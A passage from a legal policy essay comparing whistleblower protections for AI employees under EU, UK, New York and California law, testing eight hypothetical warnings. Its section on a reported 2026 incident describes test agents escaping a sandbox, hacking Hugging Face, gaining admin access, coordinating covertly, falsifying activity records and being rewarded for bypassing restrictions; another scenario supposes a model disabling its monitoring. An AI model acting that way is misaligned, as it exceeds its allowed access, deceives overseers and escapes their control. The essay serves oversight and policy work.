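The Office invites insiders to report more than the Directive covers. In guidance quoted by AIWI, it welcomes information about possible violations and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". That would include the nerve-agent filter, and perhaps a lawful chatbot that makes people distrust elections. A regulator has good reason to ask for such information, because it may reveal a breach that the employee hasn't recognised. But the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies only if their reports concern breaches within its scope. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, also says that an employee in California can use the channel but gets no EU protection against retaliation.

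An anonymous reporter whose employer identifies her keeps the Directive's protection if her report met its conditions. If the Office invited warnings like hers but the Directive does not cover them, she has little protection beyond her anonymity. Her anonymity may not last long on a safety team of six, where a detailed account of one test can reveal who wrote it.

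## UK law: a fixed list of wrongs and a stricter test for telling the public

British law has a fixed list of wrongs that a worker may report, which includes danger to a person's health or safety as well as breaches of law. If the engineer who distrusts the nerve-agent filter worked in London, she therefore wouldn't have to show that her company had breached any duty. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added the list to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* as section 43B. Northern Ireland has its own similar legislation.

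### The list in section 43B

A worker must disclose information that, in her reasonable belief, tends to show that one of the following has happened, is happening or is likely to happen:

1. a criminal offence;
2. a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
3. a miscarriage of justice;
4. danger to the health or safety of any individual;
5. sexual harassment, since April 2026;
6. damage to the environment;
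7. deliberate concealment of information about any of these.

The health-and-safety category doesn't require illegality or a minimum number of victims. A worker who expects a lawful chatbot feature to kill 49 people, or one, can report it, whether or not the deaths would happen in a single incident. Section 43B also covers harm regardless of how the model causes it, whether a criminal directs a cyberattack step by step or the model carries it out alone. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that AI laws do the same and protect reports of public dangers "independent of pathway".

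The section also omits the words "substantial" and "specific". The requirement that a disclosure contain *information* may have some of the same effect, since test transcripts are information but a general prediction of extinction is only an opinion.

The category of legal obligations is broad because it covers a failure by any "person", not only the employer, to meet an obligation under any country's law. An engineer in London could therefore report a customer's unlawfully discriminatory hiring tool or a developer's breach of California's SB 53.

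Misinformation qualifies only if it breaks a law or puts someone in danger, as false medical advice might. The list leaves out unemployment and entrenched inequality but includes environmental damage, so a data centre worker could report that the site's generators pollute the air even if the company has a permit for them.

A disclosure doesn't qualify for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it. So someone who tests models with classified information about weapons might lose all protection by revealing that information, however serious the danger.

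### What "likely" means

The meaning of "likely" matters a great deal when a warning concerns a harm that hasn't happened yet. In *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected a claim by a man who had warned that a client company could breach employment law. Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures* reports that "likely" required more than a possibility or a risk of a breach. According to Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up*, the information had to tend to show that a breach was more probable than not.

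*Kraus* concerned legal obligations, but section 43B uses "likely" in every category. Judges usually give a word the same meaning throughout a provision, so an employer could reasonably argue that the *Kraus* test also applies to health and safety dangers.

In 2007, the Court of Appeal overturned a different part of *Kraus*, in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal had held that a worker has no protection if the legal obligation she believes in doesn't exist. The court held that a reasonable belief in the obligation is enough (Barnett, 2007, *whistleblowing kraus v penna*). That helps a worker who misunderstands a new AI law, but it doesn't settle how probable a future breach must be.

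A worker's own estimate of whether the employer will fail to act may not be enough. In *Boulding v Land Securities Trillium (Media Services) Ltd* (2006), a worker had complained about uncertified electrical equipment. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said that the likelihood of his employer failing to act did not depend solely on his view, and that the lower tribunal should have examined evidence of what the employer was likely to do. An AI company might therefore cite a planned fix that the worker did not know about.

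The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, read "likely" more generously in a 2009 disability case. It had to decide whether the effects of a woman's condition were likely to return if she stopped using her coping strategies. Brightmine's *SCA Packaging Limited v Boyle* reports that the Lords replaced "more probable than not" with "could well happen". Thompsons' *SCA Packaging Ltd v Boyle* quotes the judgment: "Who can say whether something is more than a 50/50 chance?" The Lords added that people constantly judge whether a risk calls for sensible precautions, as AI safety researchers do in their work.

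But the Lords were interpreting disability law. Later that year, in *Dandpat v The University of Bath and Another*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that their decision had not changed the meaning of "likely" in applications for interim relief, an emergency order that a dismissed worker can seek before the full hearing. In *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited*, an employment judge called the word a "(possibly unhelpful) term of art" in that context. "Likely" therefore has more than one meaning in employment law, and neither the disability case nor *Dandpat* decided what it means in section 43B. A cautious lawyer would advise a worker to assume that *Kraus* still applies.

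### A 5% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a researcher in London believes that her company's next model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. If "likely" means more probable than not and refers to the deaths, her warning doesn't qualify, even though the expected number of deaths is 500. A colleague's warning that a robot in the company's warehouse will almost certainly break someone's finger would qualify.

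The researcher can answer that the section doesn't require deaths or injuries to be likely. It covers cases where someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Passengers on an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing are in danger throughout the flight, even if it lands safely. Once the company has released the model, she is reporting a danger that already exists, so the word "likely" no longer matters. Before then, it only has to be likely that people *will be exposed* to the danger, which is easy to show if the company has set a release date.

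The wording supports her. In another category, Parliament asked whether the environment is likely to be "damaged", which suggests that it named the harm itself when that was what it meant. The law's purpose supports her too, since most safety precautions guard against accidents that probably won't happen. If the law covered only warnings of probable injury, an engineer who reported a sticking valve would seldom be protected.

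This argument helps some warnings more than others. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Chance that people will be exposed | Chance of catastrophe if they are | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has released the model | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| The company plans to release it next week | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| The company may build a much more dangerous system in ten years | 30% | 50% | 15% |

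If the catastrophe itself must be more likely than not, none of these warnings qualifies. If only exposure must be more likely than not, the warnings about the current model qualify, but the one about the future system doesn't, even though that system has the highest overall chance of catastrophe. Under the Lords' looser test, a 30% chance of exposure might be enough.

The argument also has a weakness, because almost everything exposes people to some danger. A tribunal would have to decide when a small risk becomes large enough to count, and it would be sensible to consider the number of possible deaths as well as their probability. A 5% chance of mass death would surely count, but a one in a billion chance of a single injury would not. The researcher must still show that her belief was reasonable, and her employer's lawyer will point out that *Kraus* required more than "a risk".

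### The public-interest test

In 2013, Parliament added the requirement that the worker reasonably believe her disclosure is "in the public interest", as Old Square Chambers' *Chesterton Global Limited and another v Mohamed Nurmohamed* explains.

Mr Nurmohamed worked for Chesterton, an estate agency, and reported that it was understating its profits to reduce employees' commission. His own income was at stake, but the employment tribunal accepted that he reasonably believed he was acting in the public interest. The Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal in 2017, according to Employment Cases Update's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor*. Doyle Clayton's *When is a Whistleblowing Disclosure in the Public Interest?* says the ruling depended on the character of the interest and not simply on how many people shared it, although a large number can sometimes turn a private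 interest into a public one.

Most warnings about AI dangers should pass this test easily. It is more likely to exclude a complaint about the worker's own contract. If an engineer objects to a clause only because it threatens her own equity, the interest looks private. But if the clause also keeps every departing safety researcher from describing failed tests, she has a good argument that the public has an interest too.

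The test could also exclude a danger to one person that arises from unusual circumstances, even though the list refers to "any individual". The UK government's factsheet *Employment Rights Act 2025* says that the wrongdoing will generally affect people other than the worker, but that tribunals may also consider its nature and impact and who is responsible. This limit, like the word "public" in New York's section 740, should seldom matter for widely used AI products.

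### How the conditions tighten

British law sets more conditions for reports to wider audiences, which encourages workers to report internally first. The 2024 letter's signers were willing to do so.

| Recipient | What the worker needs besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or another person responsible for the problem | Nothing more |
| A lawyer, while she is getting legal advice | Nothing more |
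| A regulator on the government's list | A reasonable belief that the matter is within its listed remit and that her information and allegations are substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press | The same belief in their truth, no motive of personal gain, one of three further conditions, and a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances |
| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | As for the press, but without the three further conditions |

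Choosing a regulator can be difficult for workers with concerns about AI, because each body on the government's list handles only certain subjects. A worker reporting a privacy breach should have little trouble finding the right one, but someone worried about a model evading its monitoring may struggle to find a body that covers this.

A worker can use the ordinary route to the press only if at least one of three conditions is met: she reasonably believes that her employer will retaliate if she reports internally or to a regulator; no regulator covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer will probably lead to evidence being concealed or destroyed; or she has already told her employer or a regulator substantially the same thing. Unlike the EU Directive, the Act doesn't set a waiting period after an earlier report. But the tribunal must consider what the recipient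 of that report did, or could reasonably have been expected to do, so a worker who contacts a newspaper an hour after emailing her manager is unlikely to win.

The tribunal also considers how serious the problem is, whether it is likely to continue or recur, and whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality the employer owes to someone else. Publishing customers' chatbot conversations would therefore be harder to justify than publishing a summary of test results.

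Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and her employer, including a confidentiality agreement, void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. If UK law had applied to the non-disparagement agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, the agreement could not have stopped him from making a protected disclosure, but it could have stopped him from complaining that AI would increase inequality, unless he could connect the complaint to a wrong on the list.

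Section 43H lets a worker take an *exceptionally serious failure* straight to the public, even if she has not reported it to anyone else and does not fear retaliation. She must reasonably believe that her information and allegations are substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably, which depends in particular on whom she tells. The "failure" can be a danger that breaks no law, and neither the EU Directive nor New York's section 740 would protect her for taking such a danger to the press.

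But the section requires that the failure actually be exceptionally serious, not just that the worker believes it is. *Dismissing employees*, official guidance on Northern Ireland's equivalent rule, states that this is a question of fact that only a tribunal or arbitrator can decide. The Act doesn't explain how to judge the seriousness of a failure that turns out not to exist. An employee who goes to a newspaper about an alarming transcript that proves to be a testing error may lose her protection, even if her belief in the danger was reasonable.

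The biologist whose company is about to release a model that helps with making a pathogen has about as strong a case under section 43H as anyone could. She would still be wise to tell a journalist that the safeguards fail without explaining how to defeat them. A researcher who estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe would have to persuade the tribunal that a small chance of enormous harm is already an exceptionally serious failure. That argument seems right, but the researcher would have to risk her job before finding out whether the tribunal accepted it.

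### Adding to the list

Parliament can extend the list by naming a new subject, as it recently did with sexual harassment. Workers could already report some harassment under other categories, such as danger to health and safety (the government's factsheet) or breach of a legal obligation (FSP's *How has the Employment Rights Act 2025 expanded the whistleblowing framework?*). The new category took effect on 6 April 2026, according to CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*. The government expects the change to make the law clearer and perhaps encourage more people to speak up.

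An AI category could help in the same way, because an engineer who saw "loss of control of an AI system" on the list wouldn't have to work out whether a model's escape had endangered anyone's health. But if Parliament copied the phrase "is likely to occur" from the harassment category, employers could again argue that a 5% risk doesn't count. Referring to a "material risk" of losing control would avoid that problem, though tribunals would then have to decide which risks were material.

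A new criminal offence would also widen what workers can report. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Developing such a system intentionally or recklessly would be a crime. The bill would also require ministers to specify automated AI research as a restricted objective, and would make pursuing that objective a crime.

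If the bill passed, a worker who saw her company's models designing and running AI experiments without human approval at each important stage could report a crime in progress, without having to estimate the chance of catastrophe. But the bill also treats people who take part in an offence as having committed it, so an engineer who reported her own project might have to explain her role in it. Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind, introduced by individual members of Parliament, very rarely become law.

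Widening the list would not guarantee that anyone acted on a report. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, no legal mechanism starts an investigation if the employer chooses not to investigate, and an employment tribunal can decide whether the employer mistreated the worker but can't investigate her warning. An independent whistleblowing office with the power to investigate would address this criticism. It would not by itself make any new danger reportable. But if the government listed it as the regulator for AI risks, a worker could take a warning there without meeting the stricter conditions for going to the press.

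## Eight warnings tested against the definitions

The definitions are easier to compare when each is applied to the same warnings. Suppose a large frontier developer sells its models in Europe and has offices in New York, California, Dublin and London. One employee in each office has good evidence for each of the eight warnings below. Her managers know what she knows, have done nothing about it and have told no authority. Each employee reports to a recipient that her local law allows. The California employee is a covered employee, whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

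The S. 1792 column assumes that Congress passes the bill. The SB 53 column shows only the protection that Act adds, so section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code may still protect a report of illegality that SB 53 doesn't cover. No court has ruled on any of these warnings, and the entries are interpretations of the wording. An asterisk means that a court or a named legal commentator has discussed words that help decide the entry, usually in relation to different facts.

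| Warning | New York section 740 | S. 1792 | SB 53 | EU law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A hiring model rejects older applicants disproportionately | Covered* | Covered | Not covered | Unclear until December 2027, then covered | Covered |
| 2. People widely use a model to produce lawful political falsehoods | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3. Company data link a chatbot to 60 self-harm deaths in separate events | Covered* | Covered | Not covered* | Covered | Covered |
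| 4. The company secures its model weights poorly | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Covered* | Covered |
| 5. The published safety framework describes a test that nobody ran | Unclear until January 2027*, then covered | Unclear | Covered* | Unclear | Covered |
| 6. Agents under evaluation can reach outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear* | Unclear* | Unclear |
| 7. A model evades oversight in internal tests, and the employee sees a 1% chance of mass harm | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
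| 8. The employee thinks the company is moving too fast | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Rejected applicants and sixty deaths

New York's section 740 covers the hiring model through the words "in violation of law, rule or regulation". The employee doesn't have to name the law. In the *Cueto* decision, published by the New York State Courts, a trial judge repeated a rule from the state's highest court that a plaintiff's complaint need only identify the practice she objected to. But section 740 requires a practice "of the employer", so the entry assumes that the company uses the model to choose its own staff. If the company only sells the model to other employers, it is unclear whether section 740 covers the warning. S. 1792, which refers to "any violation of Federal law", and UK law, which covers a failure by any person, would still cover the customer's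 conduct.

A gap in rejection rates isn't always unlawful, and US courts disagree about whether rejected applicants can rely on one under federal age discrimination law. These entries say "covered" because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken. SB 53 doesn't cover her report because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a model to do one of three things, and rejecting an applicant isn't among them. This matters little in California, where section 1102.5 already protects the report. Her colleague in Dublin has to identify a breach of data protection law or wait until the AI Act's duties on hiring systems apply.

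The sixty deaths are harder to report in California than anywhere else. New York covers them as a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and S. 1792 covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report a death to which a model led "directly or indirectly", and this company has reported none. UK law requires only that someone's health or safety has been endangered. California's SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries "arising from a single incident". Each of these deaths is a separate event, so they would fail that test however many there were.

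LawAI says that deaths that occur through separate channels and at different times might not qualify. The deaths in this chatbot example more clearly fall outside the definition, because they must also result from one of the three listed things. The closest is conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it, but California treats encouraging a suicide as a different crime.

The employee needs evidence connecting the sixty deaths to the chatbot, such as conversations in which it discouraged users from seeking help. The deaths alone are not enough, because at the US suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 of every ten million American users would die by suicide annually even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

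*Cueto* shows how a claim can fail without such a connection. The plaintiff had complained in January 2024 that a visibly ill manager was working unmasked among colleagues. The judge dismissed her claim, holding that a danger must rest on "more than mere speculation". He distinguished the case from an appeal decision that had accepted a similar complaint from early in the covid-19 pandemic, before vaccines were available. The outcomes differed because the background risk had changed. An employee at an AI company can use records of earlier deaths to show the background risk.

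### Unsecured weights and a test nobody ran

S. 1792 is the only one of the five definitions that lists poor security for AI models separately. The employee has to show a lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire the model, which is easy if a former contractor can still download it. EU law also covers such a lapse through the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, and Koivula and Koch use inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a reportable breach.

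The UK has no equivalent duty, but its whistleblowing law covers breaches of any country's law. A company that sells a frontier model in the EU has to obey the AI Act, so an engineer in London can report the same breach as her colleague in Dublin. She is probably safest reporting it to her employer, since British regulators don't enforce the AI Act.

An engineer in New York can't rely on the duty in this way, because Section 740, as the New York State Senate publishes it, limits "law, rule or regulation" to federal, state and local law. She would have to describe a danger to the public that depends on someone stealing the model and then misusing it, and a judge could easily call that speculative. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks. She will then have a better argument if her company's framework promises better security than the company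 has.

The SB 53 entry is unclear because it also depends on what the company promised. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, which include theft of model weights only if someone is hurt. An engineer could also use that route, but being allowed to report doesn't stop her employer from firing her for it.

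SB 53 gives the clearest protection to an employee who warns about the test that nobody ran. LawAI confirms that any employee may report a large developer for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about that framework. The engineer in London can report the same breaches.

In New York, the judge in *Cueto* cited an appeal decision about an employee handbook and held that complaints about breaches of "internal company policies" can't support a claim. A published framework differs from a handbook because it is a statement to the public, but until the RAISE Act applies, the employee has to argue that the statement unlawfully misled somebody. Under S. 1792, she would similarly have to report the false description as a deceptive business practice or a fraud on investors, because no federal statute requires a framework. In the EU, skipping one test breaches the AI Act only if the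 company's remaining evaluations are inadequate, which an engineer may be unable to judge.

### The Hugging Face incident

The warning about agents comes from a real event in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards, but it had meant to keep the models off the internet. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

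OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". According to the company's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. The company found that its training may have encouraged this behaviour, because some agents had earned rewards after getting round restrictions.

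METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day, 26 August. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 later joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, and some joined after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task.

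Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, explains in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what staff knew and how managers responded, which are the facts that matter most to a whistleblower.

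By that account, there were things to report well before July:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised system offline. Evaluations resumed on 7 July with new restrictions, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

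OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. At least one former employee had thought about the problem before that. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, as having focused at OpenAI on what happens when models become good enough to cheat their way through the systems they run on.

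### Could an employee have warned a regulator?

Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether existing US law would have protected an employee who foresaw the breach and told the government. The answer depends partly on when she spoke. Before any agent escaped, a general concern like Herbert-Voss's would probably have been too vague to meet a test based on danger. By late May, an employee could have described what particular agents had done. After 27 June, she could have added that the company had noticed and let the evaluation continue.

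In California, one possible report was that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to notify the state. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that might apply. They consider its requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to meet.

KQED says more firmly that the Act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and Arnold and Llerena note that this one was designed to measure hacking ability. They wrote in July, when outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had developed a way to falsify records of what they had done. That makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, although the falsifications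 METR saw were small tests, and Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services had already said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An employee can hardly be confident of showing that OpenAI broke a duty to report when the office that receives the reports says the company had none. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

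Snow's answer doesn't settle whether a covered employee could have warned of a catastrophic risk beforehand, because that warning would have concerned possible harm. Agents that escape and attack other companies on their own fit two of the Act's three categories, evading control and carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to foresee a single incident causing harm above the Act's threshold. A break-in at a company that hosts datasets doesn't obviously threaten harm on that scale, or any harm to public health or safety. She could have argued that the next target might be a hospital, but in June she would only have been guessing.

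New York's section 740 has no death threshold, but it too requires a danger to public health or safety, unless the employee reports a violation. Hacking is a crime, so an engineer might report the intrusion as a violation. KQED quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute as saying that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and without intent it is hard to say who committed a crime. The engineer might still reasonably believe that a crime was under way, since she isn't expected to know the law of computer misuse in detail. An engineer in London could make the same argument, since UK law also lists criminal offences among the things employees may report, and a data breach may endanger nobody's health.

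S. 1792, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would have come closest to protecting her. It covers dangers to national security, health and safety, and the decision on 27 June looks like the sort of failure to respond that its sponsors had in mind. Timing could still have defeated her claim. If she had written to a senator on 7 July, she would have had to explain why the new restrictions weren't enough. They proved inadequate a day later, but a court would judge her belief by what she knew when she wrote. The bill's separate category for security lapses might not have helped either, because it refers to technology that a "person" could acquire, and an AI agent isn't a person.

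EU protection for reports under the AI Act began on 2 August, after the attack. An employee in Dublin who gave the same warning now might still be unprotected. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release, and Koivula and Koch doubt whether the EU's rules protect reports about risks from purely internal use. OpenAI's commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, though Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. The employee would be wise to base her report on Sol's share, small as it is, because Sol is not a purely internal model.

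A regulator might still have listened to her. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Mission Local reports that California's attorney general has opened an investigation. But an employee who approached a regulator in June could not have known whether she would keep her job.

### A 1% chance of mass harm

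Suppose a model has repeatedly switched off its monitoring in internal tests. The company will release it next month, in Europe and elsewhere, without changing anything. The employee puts the chance of mass harm at 1%.

That figure is a problem for her in the United States. A New York judge could accept that the tests happened but still find the link between a test and a disaster too speculative. *Cueto* also quotes an older decision under which section 740 requires "a certain quantum of dangerous activity". S. 1792 refers to a danger that AI "may pose", which seems slightly less strict, but the danger must still be specific.

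SB 53 suits this warning better. It names "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and it requires a "foreseeable and material risk" rather than a probable harm. A 1% chance of thousands of deaths is material in the ordinary sense. The entry is "unclear" because the Act also requires a "specific and substantial danger", and a judge could read that phrase to require a higher probability.

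In the EU the 1% hardly matters, because the employee reports that her company is very likely to breach its duty to mitigate a risk of losing control. Her evidence is the decision to release the model unchanged. In the UK, she would have more trouble if she relied on danger to health or safety, because a tribunal might read "likely" as more probable than not. She can best avoid that dispute by reporting the expected breach of the EU's AI Act, which is more probable than not.

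These two entries would change to "unclear" if the company added a modest safeguard and recorded the remaining risk as acceptable, because it would then be doubtful whether there was a breach. The American entries would change less, because coverage under those laws depends on how dangerous the model still is.

### Lawful falsehoods and a company in a hurry

The political falsehoods break no law and endanger nobody's health, so New York's definition doesn't cover them. SB 53 excludes them because propaganda isn't in any of its three categories. S. 1792 might cover a foreign government's campaign, but not widespread use by ordinary partisans.

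The EU entry is unclear. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on "society as a whole", and the Code of Practice names harmful manipulation, so the employee could report that her company never assessed this risk. But the company would answer that much weaker models can also write false leaflets, so the risk isn't specific to its most capable one. If she is right about the AI Act, a colleague in London can report the same breach under the UK list. Otherwise, nothing on that list covers the colleague's report.

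No definition covers an employee whose only concern is that the company is moving too fast. Many people in the industry seem to share her view. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, opens with findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". She could quote them in California, but a finding imposes no duty that a company can break. Her warning would fail in New York and under S. 1792 because she has identified no specific danger, and in London because she has offered an opinion rather than information.

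An employee who thinks her company is moving too fast may have a better warning than she realises. If her concern is that the company skipped a promised test to meet a deadline, she can report the skipped test, and SB 53 protects her. If she is worried because nobody has fixed the access controls on the model weights, S. 1792 would cover that. She has nothing to report only if she can defend every individual step and still believes the schedule as a whole is reckless. That view is coherent and perhaps correct, but it would give a regulator little to inspect.

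### Where the definitions agree and disagree

None of the eight warnings clearly falls under all five definitions. The warning about sixty deaths comes closest, with four. The definitions also disagree most about this warning, because SB 53 excludes it outright. They divide in a similar way over the warning about the hiring model, but section 1102.5 fills most of that gap in California. It fills the gap for the deaths only if the company has also broken a law. All five definitions exclude a bare complaint about speed, and none clearly covers the warning about agents, the only one of the eight based on a documented incident.

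UK law clearly covers five of the eight warnings, more than any other. Three of the five are clearly covered only because the company has to obey foreign legislation, the AI Act or SB 53. The other two are the hiring model and the deaths. SB 53, which California wrote specifically for frontier AI, clearly covers only the test that nobody ran. Eight examples can't rank whole legal systems, and SB 53 would do better on a set with more warnings about weapons.

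The laws give different results because they require the employee to prove different things. EU law handles the 1% risk well because the AI Act already requires companies to mitigate it, so she only has to show that her company won't. New York law can protect a warning about sixty deaths even if no legislature has ever regulated chatbots, but it may not protect a warning about improbable deaths, however many there could be.

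## Choices in drafting a definition of reportable AI danger

Most of the differences between these laws come from a few separate decisions, which someone drafting a new definition can combine in other ways.

### A list of mechanisms or any serious harm

A drafter can list the ways in which AI might cause harm, as California did, or cover any harm that is severe enough. With a list, employers know what to expect, and the new law covers only harms that older laws miss. A list may also win votes. AIWI suspected that the limits in the early draft of SB 53 came partly from a wish to avoid objections over its effect on startups. LawAI observed that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor, had approved of SB 53.

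A list of reportable dangers leaves some out. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, a commentary on the early draft, AIWI gives the example of a model that badly mismanages an electricity grid. The damage could exceed $1 billion and still fit none of the draft's four categories. AIWI wanted the Legislature to drop the categories or add a "catch-all" for any risk that met the damage threshold. The Legislature did neither. The grid failure would probably fall outside the enacted law too, unless the model had also evaded someone's control. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls the range of reportable subjects narrow for this reason.

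AIWI's argument seems right for a whistleblower law, because a death in a blackout is as serious as a death from a nerve agent. Ganz and Koch would prefer New York's wording to California's, but they advise even a legislature that keeps a threshold of 50 deaths to avoid specifying how the deaths must occur. A list can still be useful as examples. An engineer who sees "evading control" on the list knows that the law covers her, and a colleague who foresees a grid failure can rely on the general words. The drafter has to introduce the examples with "including", or a judge may treat the list as complete.

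### A number or a word

AIWI wanted a lower threshold than the early draft's 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, to reduce "false negatives", cases where people keep quiet about a risk that turns out to be catastrophic. It pointed out that such a risk may at first just "look odd", and asked what would happen to a researcher who had reason to expect only $500 million in damage.

Lowering the casualty threshold allows more warnings to qualify, but some employees will still be unsure whether theirs do. If the threshold is 100 deaths, an employee whose estimate runs from 80 to 120 can't tell whether her warning qualifies. Lowering it to 50 creates the same problem for someone whose estimate runs from 40 to 60. The problem disappears only when the threshold is a single death or serious injury, because employees then don't have to estimate how many people would be harmed.

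The alternative is a word such as "substantial". New York and Illinois both use it for private employers. LawAI cites the Illinois law, which protects a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It also cites a Colorado bill, HB25-1212, which would have protected AI employees who reported a "substantial risk to public safety or security" even if the developer was complying with every law. "Risk" fits an unlikely harm better than "danger" does. The bill's quoted wording also omits "specific", the word that most hinders early warnings.

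One advantage of the familiar phrase "substantial and specific danger" is that three decades of decisions have interpreted it, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments to S. 1792. They would keep the phrase but delete the bill's requirement of a "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that no comparable statute makes an employee show both that a danger exists and that her employer responded inadequately, and that a company could use even a cosmetic response as a defence. They see no clear benefit in the requirement, and deleting it would also remove the doubt about first warnings.

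A drafter can also combine a number with a general term, by protecting reports of any substantial danger, "including a material risk of ten or more deaths". An employee with a good estimate that meets the number is then sure of protection, and one who has no estimate can still rely on the word "substantial". California instead used its number as a minimum, which a danger that breaks no law must meet before a covered employee can report it.

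### Improbable catastrophes

The standard of "substantial and specific danger" gives judges no guidance on whether a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is substantial. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government might safely run a single project to build very advanced AI, explains that an employee may struggle to prove such a danger because experts disagree about AI risks and the nature and timing of the harm may be extremely hard to determine in advance. The paper describes a proposal to protect an employee who reasonably believes that her disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident.

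Suppose an employee thinks that telling a regulator would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Under this proposal, she wouldn't need to argue about whether 1% is likely enough, but her protection would depend on what she expects the regulator to do. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. An employee who knew this might reasonably expect her report to achieve nothing, and she would then fail the test however serious the danger was. The proposal also sets no obvious minimum for how much a report must reduce the risk, and a colleague with only a general fear of AI could believe that his letter makes catastrophe very slightly less likely.

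It would be better to tell judges to weigh probability and severity together. However, anyone could then make a tiny probability look important by multiplying it by enough deaths. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, more than most industrial accidents kill. The best protection is to require facts about a particular system or flaw, as the Federal Circuit does, without also requiring that the harm be likely or near.

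### Rights, elections and equality

The signers of the 2024 letter named entrenched inequality and misinformation alongside human extinction, so a definition limited to physical harm would leave out much of what they asked for. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2018) considered whistleblower protection as a response to algorithmic bias, which trade secrecy can hide from outsiders. There is a good argument for a broader definition, because outsiders can't inspect an unfair hiring model or a dangerous one, and in both cases an employee may be the only person able to describe the problem.

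The argument against this is that a judge would have to decide how much unfairness is substantial. People broadly agree that a death is a harm, but they agree much less about elections, where one side often sees the other's persuasion as manipulation.

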